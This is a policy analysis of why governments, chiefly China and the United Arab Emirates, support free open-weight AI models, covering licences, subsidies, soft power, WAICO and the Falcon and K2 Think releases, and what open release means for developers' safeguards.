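# Free open-weight AI models as a state strategy for influence, and what it means for safeguards

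## What open-weight release is, and why a state would pay for it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can download, run and change it. Most such models are free. Private companies publish many of them for their own reasons, but some governments also support open release. China's leadership encourages it as a matter of policy, and state funders in the Gulf have paid for models that their institutes then gave away. Training a leading model is expensive, so a state that supports giving one away presumably expects something in return. What it expects matters for safety because a developer that sells a model has a reason to keep its customers content, while one that gives a model away may have to satisfy someone else, such as the state that supports it.

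### Weights, licences and derivatives

A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers learned in a long and costly training run. They determine what the model produces for any input, and a comparatively short program does the arithmetic. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

Developers of closed models keep the weights file to themselves. Outsiders can use these models only through the developer's website, app, or application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Every request passes through machines that the developer controls or has chosen.

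An open-weight release puts a model's weights on a public site, usually Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. A fully open-source release would also include the training data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, points out that users cannot reproduce the model from scratch without them. The weights alone are enough to run and alter a model, which is why the study treats them as the part that matters most for governance. In public discussion, people often use "open source" for both kinds of release.

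A licence comes with the file and sets the legal terms. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief on Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), found that those terms were becoming looser. Alibaba and the startup DeepSeek had restricted some of their 2024 models, but Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, both from 2025, carry standard software licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. However, Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 under its own licence. The main restriction, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, is that a company selling access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Willison also praised Moonshot for using the term "open weight" and never "open source".

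A derivative is a model made by training a released model further or altering it in some other way. Most of the world's smaller AI projects start this way because a derivative inherits the original's general abilities, so developers only have to adapt it to local needs.

### What a ministry gets, and what it still lacks

On 11 October 2025 the permanent secretary of Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance unveiled Sunflower, a model for the country's many languages. Its developer, Sunbird AI, has been a government partner since 2023. The ministry called the model homegrown in *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*, but it is derived from Alibaba's Qwen 3. The project's research paper, *Sunflower* (2026), describes two versions built this way, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and its reach abroad, called Qwen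 a practical choice because it combines low cost with strong performance.

Governments are usually advised either to build a language model or to buy access to a commercial one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) presents the decision this way and notes that the leading sellers are often foreign companies under foreign law. Downloading an open-weight model is a middle course. The ministry or its contractor gets a working model, the right to adapt it, and a copy that nobody can switch off. If it runs the model on its own machines, citizens' questions stay there. An earlier version of the Sunflower paper, *Sunflower* (2025), includes one such question as a sample prompt, written in a local language and about applying for a passport. Adapting an open model also takes less data, less computing and fewer staff than starting from scratch, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future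 Through Sovereign AI Models*, which describes how Singapore took this approach with its SEA-LION models.

The ministry still needs hardware to run the model. One good graphics card is enough for a small model such as a later Sunflower version with 9 billion parameters, which takes up about 19 gigabytes, or half that when compressed, according to Sunbird's usage guide, *Sunflower Qwen3.5 9B*. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, some eighty times as much. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the preceding B200 type. Analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* expect few users to run it on their own equipment. A ministry that wants the strongest free model will therefore probably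 rent computers from a cloud company, which may also be foreign, and this would bring back much of the dependence that the download seemed to remove. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Huawei already markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere on the continent.

A government that downloads an open-weight model also needs people to collect text in the local languages, train the derivative model, test it and keep it running. Uganda had Sunbird to do this, but many ministries have no equivalent.

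A downloaded model can be kept permanently, but models age quickly, and users depend on the developer for newer ones. Sunbird AI could build its preview release, *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, on a newer Qwen because Alibaba had published one. Sunbird has no claim on the next version, and whether it gets one depends on Alibaba and the Chinese government. In July 2026, Chinese authorities discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to Reuters reporting carried in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

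The ministry also gets some things it did not ask for. When China Media Project asked Sunflower which model it was, the reply was Alibaba's Qwen-3. That is harmless enough, but it shows how much of the original model survives in a derivative. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that China's content rules shape developers' work there from the collection of training data onwards.

### What the developer gives up

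The developer of a closed model can record requests and check them for misuse, close the account of a customer who is planning a fraud, and withdraw or replace the model overnight if a serious flaw turns up. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies outside its own service. It cannot recall those copies or stop people from making more. It also cannot monitor use or ban anyone, because the model runs on other people's machines and requires no account. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes that anyone with enough computing power can run K3 without interacting with its maker.

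A licence restores only a little of this control. Moonshot's terms may bind large cloud companies, which have lawyers and something to lose, but they do much less to restrain a user who downloads the file and ignores them. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work, although Meta's licence expressly forbade military use. They say the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that models are hard to monitor after release and directs developers of open-weight models towards precautions beforehand.

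The developer keeps some control, because many people use open-weight models through its own app or API, where it can monitor use and refuse requests as a closed developer can. But the users it most needs to monitor also have the most reason to download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

A safeguard is any measure that makes a model less likely to cause or assist serious harm. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot monitor its users or withdraw the model, so it has to put its safeguards in place before publication. Anyone who holds the weights can then try to train those safeguards away. The remaining protection therefore depends on how much the developer spent on safeguards in advance and how much of that work can survive retraining.

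### Soft power, standards and other motives

The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term soft power for getting others to want what you want through attraction rather than payment or force. A free model can serve this purpose, as a scholarship programme or a popular film industry can. Two days after Moonshot released K3's weights, China's state news agency, Xinhua, published *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), which presented the new generation of Chinese models as a way to close an "intelligence gap" for poorer countries and contrasted them with Western companies that keep their technology to themselves. The article is good evidence of how Beijing wants the world to see such releases, but poor evidence of why Moonshot released K3. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (CSET,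 March 2026), by Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen, finds that the US and Chinese governments' AI action plans both call for open models, and treats such models as an instrument of soft power for each government.

Standards influence means shaping the formats, tools and rules that others build to, either through formal standards bodies or because everyone already uses your product. K3 illustrates the second route in both directions, with no committee vote in either case. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, advertises an API compatible with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. So many programmers had written software for the American formats that a Chinese competitor found it worthwhile to copy them. K3's unusual internal design also led the vLLM team to rework how their program manages memory, and that change now serves every model of a similar type, whoever makes it. *Open models and practical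 propagation*, from the Barcelona research centre CIDOB, argues that large-scale adoption could in time give China power over the technology's standards, direction and values. That is a forecast, and the K3 example suggests that this kind of influence still flows from America as well.

A release motive is something a developer or its funder may hope to gain by publishing weights. One is influence, which covers both goodwill and a say in standards. Another is revenue. The weights earn nothing directly, but Meinhardt and colleagues describe developers who count on having many users to bring in customers for paid products, and Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, is well placed to profit. A third is prestige, which matters to individuals as much as to nations. Researchers at these companies win standing among their peers abroad by publishing strong models.

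Independence from foreign suppliers is a more defensive aim. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the following month. Chinese laboratories then hurried to produce their own language models, and many at first built on Meta's Llama. A government that depends on foreign chips and models has reason to want good domestic models that all its companies and universities can share.

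Demand for domestic chips is the motive with the weakest evidence. Policy Circle's commentary *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* suggests that free models can bring business to Chinese clouds, chips and engineers, much as the free Android system gave Google commercial power in other markets. That could happen, but at K3's launch the hardware that vLLM supported came from Nvidia and AMD, so a foreign user who followed its instructions would have been buying American chips. The argument for domestic benefits is stronger. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models make AI cheap to deploy in China's factories, logistics and robotics, and that the country's industrial strength in turn reinforces the models. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of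 Representatives, likewise describes a Chinese policy that covers everything from chips to applications and aims at the practical use of AI. A state with those priorities could consider free models worth supporting even without foreign users.

A release can have several of these motives at once, and a developer's motives may differ from its backer's. Moonshot may want licence fees from cloud companies while officials in Beijing want gratitude from Indonesia. Releasing the same model serves both aims, so a release alone is weak evidence of the motive behind it.

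### From Falcon to the draft export rules

Four dates mark the course of events so far.

- 2023: the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, releases the Falcon models with open weights.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Its quality and low cost shock investors, and the chip designer Nvidia suffers the largest one-day loss of value of any company in the history of the US stock market.
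- 16 July 2026: Moonshot announces Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* concedes that it trails the best closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but claims that it beats the others tested. The weights follow on 27 July.
- 16 October 2026: China's commerce ministry proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies, though not on anything already public.

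In under four years, open-weight models went from a Gulf institute's bid for attention to something that China's government considers valuable enough to guard.

### The market argument

One hopeful argument about AI safety is that customers will push developers to provide it. Companies and public bodies do not want a model that leaks their data, insults their clients or opens their systems to intruders. They can test several models before choosing one, and switch if it causes these problems. A developer that neglected safety would therefore lose sales, so any developer that wanted to stay in business would pay for safeguards whether or not the law required them.

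Even where everyone pays, the argument holds only if buyers notice a defect and suffer from it. Buyers notice visible safeguards, which ordinary users run into, such as a refusal to answer a plainly harmful request. They have much less reason to ask about robust safeguards, which still work when a determined person tries to defeat them, including by retraining the model. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' letters will object to rude replies. But if a stranger uses the same model to write malicious software, the bank may never find out, and the harm will mostly fall on others.

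When a model is free, users cannot press for safeguards by withholding payment. They may still have some leverage, because they can decline a model they distrust, and a backer that seeks influence needs willing users at least as much as a seller needs customers. But the backer has to win over different people than a seller does. These are foreign ministries and programmers if it wants influence, fellow researchers if it wants prestige, and perhaps nobody abroad if it wants independence. It is unclear whether any of them would insist on robust safeguards, or whether a developer or its backer would pay for such safeguards if none of them did.

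## How China's government promotes free model releases

China's government has encouraged open-source software since the early 2000s and has promoted open AI models energetically since 2025. Many foreign analysts conclude that free release has become a tool of state strategy, in which companies publish the weights and Beijing gains goodwill, more influence over standards and some protection from American export controls. Much of the evidence supports this view, but official policy encourages developers to publish weights without requiring it, and most of the known subsidies help closed models as much as open ones.

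### AI as an international public good

Premier Li Qiang applied the phrase "public good" to AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The Kashmir Monitor reported that he also promised a more open approach to sharing China's open-source AI technologies and products. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can be shut out. Chinese officials use the phrase more loosely, for something a country provides for the benefit of all. Published weights come fairly close to the economists' meaning too, since a download in one country leaves no less for others, but the chips needed to run them do not.

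The other stock phrase is the "intelligence gap", sometimes translated as the "AI divide". In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, delivered at the same conference a year later, Xi (2026) promised to help the Global South bridge the divide and warned against "new historical injustice in AI". He added that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security too far. He presumably aimed both remarks at the United States, which restricts chip exports and whose leading companies keep their best models closed.

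This account is flattering to China, but it has some substance, since Uganda's ministry got a usable model out of Alibaba's release. The account also gives Beijing a respectable public reason for a policy it may favour on other grounds.

### The policy texts, 2021 to 2026

China's five-year plans set priorities for ministries, provinces and state investment. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 14th plan, which covered 2021 to 2025, made open source part of the national digital strategy. The planners encouraged open-source communities, better governance of them, and wider sharing of software, hardware designs, datasets and application services. AI was a minor topic in the plan, which appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. Its support for open source continued an older campaign for software that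 no foreign company controls. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission traces that campaign to Red Flag Linux, a government-funded substitute for Microsoft Windows.

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, quotes the initiative's call for cooperation with and assistance to developing countries. The Chinese text of that clause already contains the phrase "intelligence gap". The clause leaves the form of the assistance open, so it provided a reason to share models but no means of doing so.

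The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), presented at the 2025 Shanghai conference, has thirteen points addressed to governments, companies and researchers everywhere. The fifth calls for cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms to host their work, shared technical documents and compatible products. It also asks for technical safety guidelines for these communities. It proposes free flow only for "non-sensitive technology resources", which lets each government decide later what is sensitive. A separate point on technical standards supports established international bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. The plan provides no money and sets no deadlines or duties for any of these proposals.

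The "AI+" policy of August 2025 carries more weight inside China because the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued it as an instruction to every provincial government and ministry. They were to treat AI as an international public good, "push for AI technologies to be open-source and accessible", and help Global South countries build their own abilities. A separate item on the open-source ecosystem explicitly covers models, tools and datasets, and sets a goal of creating projects with international influence.

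In the same item, the State Council calls for a system to evaluate and reward open-source contributions, and encourages universities to count them towards students' course credit and recognise them as staff achievements. A young researcher could then get credit for publishing a model as well as for publishing a paper. But universities can ignore the suggestion, and a student would qualify by repairing an open-source tool as well as by releasing model weights.

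The timing suggests that the government adopted a practice that companies had already begun. DeepSeek's R1 came out seven months before the AI+ policy, and the Commission dates Beijing's promotion of open models to the period after DeepSeek's releases. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution in India, find no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think DeepSeek's warm reception abroad showed officials what free models could do for China, and that officials then backed such models more firmly.

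China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. Much of its wording on AI repeats the AI+ policy almost exactly, according to the Chinese AI governance newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026). Strider, an American intelligence company, reports in *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* that the plan also promotes a globally open AI ecosystem and a world organisation for AI cooperation. In the government's annual work report, delivered at the same session, Premier Li Qiang said that Chinese models were leading the global open-source ecosystem and promised further support for open-source communities.

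None of this requires companies to release their models. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), notes that laboratories such as Alibaba's remain free to become more closed under the new plan. Cheung and Wang point out that ByteDance has not released its Doubao models and that Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max while withholding the weights. Companies decide what to release for their own commercial reasons, and the state has so far let them. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, quoted by Cheung and Wang, describes a division of labour in which "the government sets the stage, the market operates".

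### Shanghai, July 2026

Xi opened the 2026 conference in person, for the first time, on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and then made three specific pledges for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for people from developing countries on AI training courses and seminars;
- centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groupings of states, among them the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations;
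- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a weather-warning system that uses AI.

No language model is on the list, perhaps because the leading models belong to companies and anyone can already download many of them. A government can promise training places and a warning system on its own authority.

On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued an action plan with other departments. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives. One is sharing an open-source ecosystem, and others cover data, cheaper access to computing power, training, safety, and rules and standards. Under the open-source initiative, the planners encourage countries to build international communities together, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

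The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a permanent body for pursuing these aims. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, ensuring that different systems work together, and supporting an open-source ecosystem. The new action plan does not name WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan the organisation's to-do list.

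Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as countries of the Global South. But The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts Russia, Belarus and Serbia among them. The term does not usually include these three countries, and their presence suggests that diplomatic alignment mattered as well as development.

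Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to offer poorer countries finance before Washington proposed an alternative. They argue that WAICO does the same with access to models. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because a bank can refuse to lend to non-members, whereas any ministry can download Qwen whether or not its government has joined WAICO. China therefore cannot use published models to reward membership, though it can offer members training, computing power and a place in discussions about standards. Chatham House explains the link between models and diplomacy more convincingly, arguing that China's bid to lead on AI rules would struggle to win support without impressive models that people around the world already use.

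### Where the public money goes

China's central and local governments spend heavily on AI, but there is much less evidence on whether they specifically fund open model releases.

The provincial-level governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, according to the Commission's staff. The staff also report that data centres in those regions were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. Kotasthane and colleagues describe provincial vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of renting computers to train a model. Neither subsidy, as described, requires companies to publish the models they train, so a company could use both to train a closed model and sell access to it.

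The Chinese government also supports demand for AI models. Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, so the government subsidises their use of models through APIs and buys licences for trained models. This money favours developers that sell access or licences, and a laboratory that published its weights without offering a paid service would get none of it.

Some government support is meant to promote openness. The Commission's paper reports that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each put millions into open-source AI, but it does not give the terms, and the two city documents it cites have titles about AI in general. The state also pays for large open datasets, which any developer can use for any kind of model.

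| Support | Who benefits first | Tied to openness? |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts on electricity | Cloud providers | No known condition |
| Computing vouchers | Companies training models | No known condition |
| Subsidised API use and licences | Users, then the companies that sell to them | No; helps paid services |
| Local investment in open-source AI | Developers in a few cities and provinces | Yes in purpose, but the terms are unclear |
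| Course credit and staff recognition | Students and academics | Yes, though code and data may count too |
| Public datasets | Any developer | The data are open; the resulting model need not be |

According to the research group Epoch AI, the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. The Commission's staff say that the Chinese increase corresponds with state funding and policy support. It does, but general subsidies for AI would probably increase the number of open and closed models alike. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the increase came from the government's encouragement of open releases and how much from the companies' own calculations.

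Subsidies that don't require free release may still make it easier. A developer that pays half the usual price for computing has less money to recover from customers, so it can better afford to give the weights away. This effect is much weaker than that of a grant paid when the weights are published.

### Why a country short of chips might give models away

The strategic case for free releases begins with China's shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. China also spends less on data centres. The four biggest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, although the Commission cites another estimate of Chinese spending of $98 billion.

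Free release could ease the chip shortage in two ways. First, when a laboratory publishes a model, its rivals can build on it instead of repeating the same expensive training, so the country gets more out of each chip. Second, people who download the weights supply their own computing power, whereas a company that serves a closed model must supply it for every request. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) makes this second argument in *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, an opinion article for a privacy professionals' association, and observes that the costs then fall on the countries that adopt the models.

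Kotasthane and colleagues reject the second argument, that scarce computing power explains why Chinese companies publish their models. They say Chinese cloud providers have had spare computing capacity and older chips can handle most requests. They also point out that Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese company, releases the most models, while smaller companies with fewer chips have often tried to charge for theirs. If scarcity were the explanation, the companies with fewer chips should release more. This comparison seems enough to refute a simple version of the theory, but the spare capacity is weaker evidence than it appears.

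Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, describes many small, scattered data centres that compete for the same advanced chips and use them inefficiently. A country can have idle machines and still be short of good ones. The objection also does not apply to the saving on training.

American export controls made the shortage worse, and Jin and colleagues looked for signs that the controls pushed Chinese programmers towards open models. They counted forks, the personal copies that programmers make of a shared project before changing it, around major US policy events. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project among projects associated with China and by 0.012 among American ones. This fits the idea that programmers turn to tools nobody can take away when access to foreign technology becomes uncertain. It is less evidence about the government's role, since both countries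 already had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls tightened.

The government also has reason to promote free releases because they can help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI software runs best on Nvidia's chips because programmers have spent years building for CUDA, Nvidia's software system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, Huawei or any other Chinese chipmaker can tune its hardware and software to that model without asking permission. That gives customers a reason to buy the chips, and their use exposes faults that the maker can fix. Liang says that Chinese products are rapidly eroding CUDA's advantage, but also that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and that Huawei cannot make enough of them. A closed developer could work with Huawei in private, but publication lets every chipmaker start at once. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for closer coordination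 between models, chips, cloud services and applications, so planners evidently care about the connection, at least within China.

The independence argument is stronger, and it applies to a Chinese ministry or bank much as it does to a Ugandan one. The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, as summarised by Cheung and Wang, argue that even a closed model from a Chinese company would leave its users at risk of being cut off. The government, the banks and the armed forces can run a model offline and retrain it on classified data only if they have the weights.

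The same argument helps sell open models abroad. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models and later reversed the order. That episode probably does more than any speech from Beijing to persuade foreign ministries to rely on open models.

### The two loops

The Commission's staff combine several of these reasons in one theory. It has two feedback loops, one in software and one in factories.

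The digital loop starts when a laboratory publishes a model. Other developers adapt it and publish their derivatives, and everyone, including the original laboratory, can learn from the results. The next models are better and attract more developers. ByteDance, for instance, adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models into a small model for captioning videos, which became one of the most popular downloads of late 2025. ByteDance could concentrate on captions because Alibaba had already paid for the general training.

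The physical loop starts when manufacturers, warehouses and robot makers deploy these cheap models. Their machines generate data that can't be collected from the internet, and engineers train better models on it for the same work. In one Guangdong factory, AI that inspected products with high-definition cameras cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved more than a million yuan a year.

Small models connect the two loops. Developers can adapt one from a published model in days, and it runs on modest hardware, so American controls on the most advanced chips do little to stop a factory from using it. If most of the economic value of AI comes from such uses, China could do very well without having the strongest model.

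The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. There are good examples of the digital loop, although its benefits are open to everyone, and an American startup can build on Qwen as easily as ByteDance can. For the physical loop, the evidence does not show that factory data reaches the laboratory that published the model. Manufacturers have good reason to keep their production data private, so it may improve only their own systems. The Commission's paper also does not establish that the Guangdong factory used an open model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered", which would be surprising if the loop were already working well.

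The Commission's staff wrote the paper, and the commissioners do not necessarily endorse it. It appropriately leaves open the central question of whether China's openness is a strategic preference or an adaptation to necessity. The theory explains domestic policy better than foreign policy.

### "Using technology to carry rules"

Zhang and Xu give the frankest explanation of how free models could extend China's influence abroad. Zhang is a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and their article appeared in a Chinese university's social science journal in June 2026. In the passages that Cheung and Wang translate, Zhang and Xu describe China offering strong open-weight models to other countries as a "digital public good". They write that countries that adopt the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". They call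 this "using technology to carry rules" and consider it more sustainable and persuasive than exporting rules alone.

Xi's speech describes the public good as a benefit to the countries that receive it, but Zhang and Xu also see it as a way to get those countries to accept Chinese rules without a negotiation. Several foreign commentators take a similar view. Zweifel-Keegan presents China's support for open models as a bid to win a contest over standards. In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, Zheng (2026) describes "open source" and "inclusive AI" as arguments for Beijing's vision of global governance.

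One academic article is weak evidence of what the state intends. It is a policy proposal by legal scholars, and scholars often propose things that governments never do. Chinese experts also disagree about open weights, and some want much tighter limits on what developers may publish. The article does show that the idea can appear in a respectable Chinese journal, and it may reach officials looking for reasons to keep supporting open release.

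Jin and colleagues find that Chinese policies regularly connect open AI with technical standards and compatible interfaces. The AI+ policy pairs open-source technology with the alignment of standards in its passage on global cooperation, and WAICO's functions include both. The government refers to coordination and consensus in these documents, but it does not say in any of them that foreign users will absorb Chinese rules along with Chinese models.

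It is also uncertain how much influence China gains when a foreign government uses a Chinese model. A ministry that adopts Qwen inherits the choices Alibaba made in training it, including those required by Chinese content law, and its programmers grow used to Alibaba's tools. However, they can retrain the model, and a standard open-source licence does not commit their government to follow Chinese law or side with China in a standards committee. Free models might help China obtain such commitments later, in a body like WAICO, from governments that already depend on Chinese technology. If Zhang and Xu are right, WAICO's members should eventually favour standards that suit Chinese models, but the organisation is only a few months old.

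## Gulf governments that fund free models

Chinese companies publish models largely for their own reasons, with encouragement from the state. In Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a government research institute built the Falcon models, and a university with close ties to the government built K2 Think and helped build the Arabic model Jais. These institutions do not depend on selling models for income, so they come closer than any Chinese company to releasing models for purely non-commercial reasons. That makes them a useful test of how much a developer spends on safeguards when revenue is not the main aim. The test is imperfect because there are commercial interests in Abu Dhabi too.

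Saudi Arabia's government also backs an Arabic model, ALLaM. Its release terms are unverified, including whether its weights are public, so this section's evidence that Gulf governments fund free models comes only from the Emirates.

### Who paid, and what they published

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which develops Falcon, is the applied research arm of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) counts the largest early Falcon among the few strong models built with public money. Training the series was expensive. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), TII rented up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips from Amazon's cloud to do it.

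Who paid for K2 Think is less clear. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) developed it at its Institute of Foundation Models and launched it jointly with G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. Cerebras, an American chipmaker, provides the hardware for the public service and was also a launch partner for K2 Think V2. The announcements of the first version (MBZUAI and G42, 2025) and the second (MBZUAI, 2026) don't give a budget or explain how the partners divided the costs. Both MBZUAI and G42 have close ties to the government. The chairman of MBZUAI's trustees and the chief executive of G42 sit on Abu Dhabi's council for AI and advanced technology, and the chief executive is also on the university's board.

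| Release | Developer and partners | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, 40B and 180B (2023) | TII | Weights, and an extract of the web data |
| K2 Think (September 2025) | MBZUAI and G42, with Cerebras hardware | Weights, code, and the data for the additional training |
| K2 Think V2 (January 2026) | MBZUAI, G42 and Cerebras | Weights, all training data, training recipes, and copies saved during training |
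| Jais 3 (November 2026) | MBZUAI's institute hosts the files | Final weights of six models |

*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first K2 Think was built on Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model whose weights are public but whose training data are not. The UAE's showpiece was therefore a derivative of a Chinese model, as Uganda's Sunflower is. MBZUAI and G42 described the first K2 Think as fully open source, from the training data onwards, but this was true only of the work done in Abu Dhabi. For the second version, MBZUAI switched to its own base model, K2-V2, and called the result the first K2 Think to be open from end to end.

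### Falcon's six days of royalties

TII at first tried to earn money from Falcon. In the original licence, TII (2023) let researchers use the models for free, but anyone who expected revenue from them had to apply for permission in writing. The default royalty was 10 per cent of the user's annual revenue from the model above $1 million. A company with $3 million of such revenue would have owed TII $200,000.

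Epoch AI's *Falcon-40B* dates the model's release to 25 May 2023. Six days later, on 31 May, TII waived the royalties and moved the model to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use. The announcement, TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), attributes the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" and mentions the UAE's position as a global AI leader. TII could afford to give up the income, and evidently valued wide use more than the royalties, which may never have amounted to much.

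TII did not stay with Apache 2.0 for its later models. The licences collected in TII's *Terms and Conditions* (2024) show two further changes of mind:

- Falcon 180B, from September 2023, was free to use, even inside a commercial product. However, a company that wanted to sell access to the model itself through an API needed a separate agreement with TII. Moonshot later put a similar restriction on Kimi K3.
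- Falcon 2, from May 2024, carried no such restriction, and neither did Falcon Mamba in August or the general Falcon licence that TII wrote in December. All three are free of royalties but bind users to an acceptable use policy.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Falcon* entry lists a 2025 model, Falcon-H1, under TII's own Falcon licence too.

The original licence and all these later ones require anyone who makes a public statement about a derivative to say prominently that it "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute", or, in the December 2024 version, words to that effect. TII stopped asking for money but still required credit, as one would expect of a developer that wants a reputation.

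### The Falcon Foundation

In February 2024, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, TII launched the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit to support Falcon and other open-source models. TII committed $300 million to it, according to *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches 'Falcon Foundation'* (2024). The foundation was to bring developers, academics and companies together to make decisions about the models, to help adapt Falcon to particular industries, and to provide computing power for further research. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* compares it to the Linux Foundation, which supports the free operating system.

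The $300 million is a pledge, and it is unclear how much of it TII has spent. The announcement mentions "responsible AI" and transparent governance, but it does not set aside any of the money for safety testing.

The research council was also building a business around the same models. Three months before the foundation appeared, the council and VentureOne launched a company called AI71. According to TII, AI71 invited developers to propose products based on Falcon and offered computing power for the best ideas. The restriction on selling access to Falcon 180B came two months before AI71's launch and would have protected any such company from competitors with bigger data centres. TII did not give that as its reason, but the timing is a reason to doubt that Falcon was purely a gift.

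### "A tool of soft power"

The plainest statement of the soft-power motive on TII's website is in a republished Fast Company ME article, *The UAE's big bet on openness is paying off*, which describes the country as "positioning AI as a strategic national asset and a tool of soft power". The phrase is the journalist's, though TII presumably liked the article, and TII's chief researcher, Hakim Hacid, gave an interview for it.

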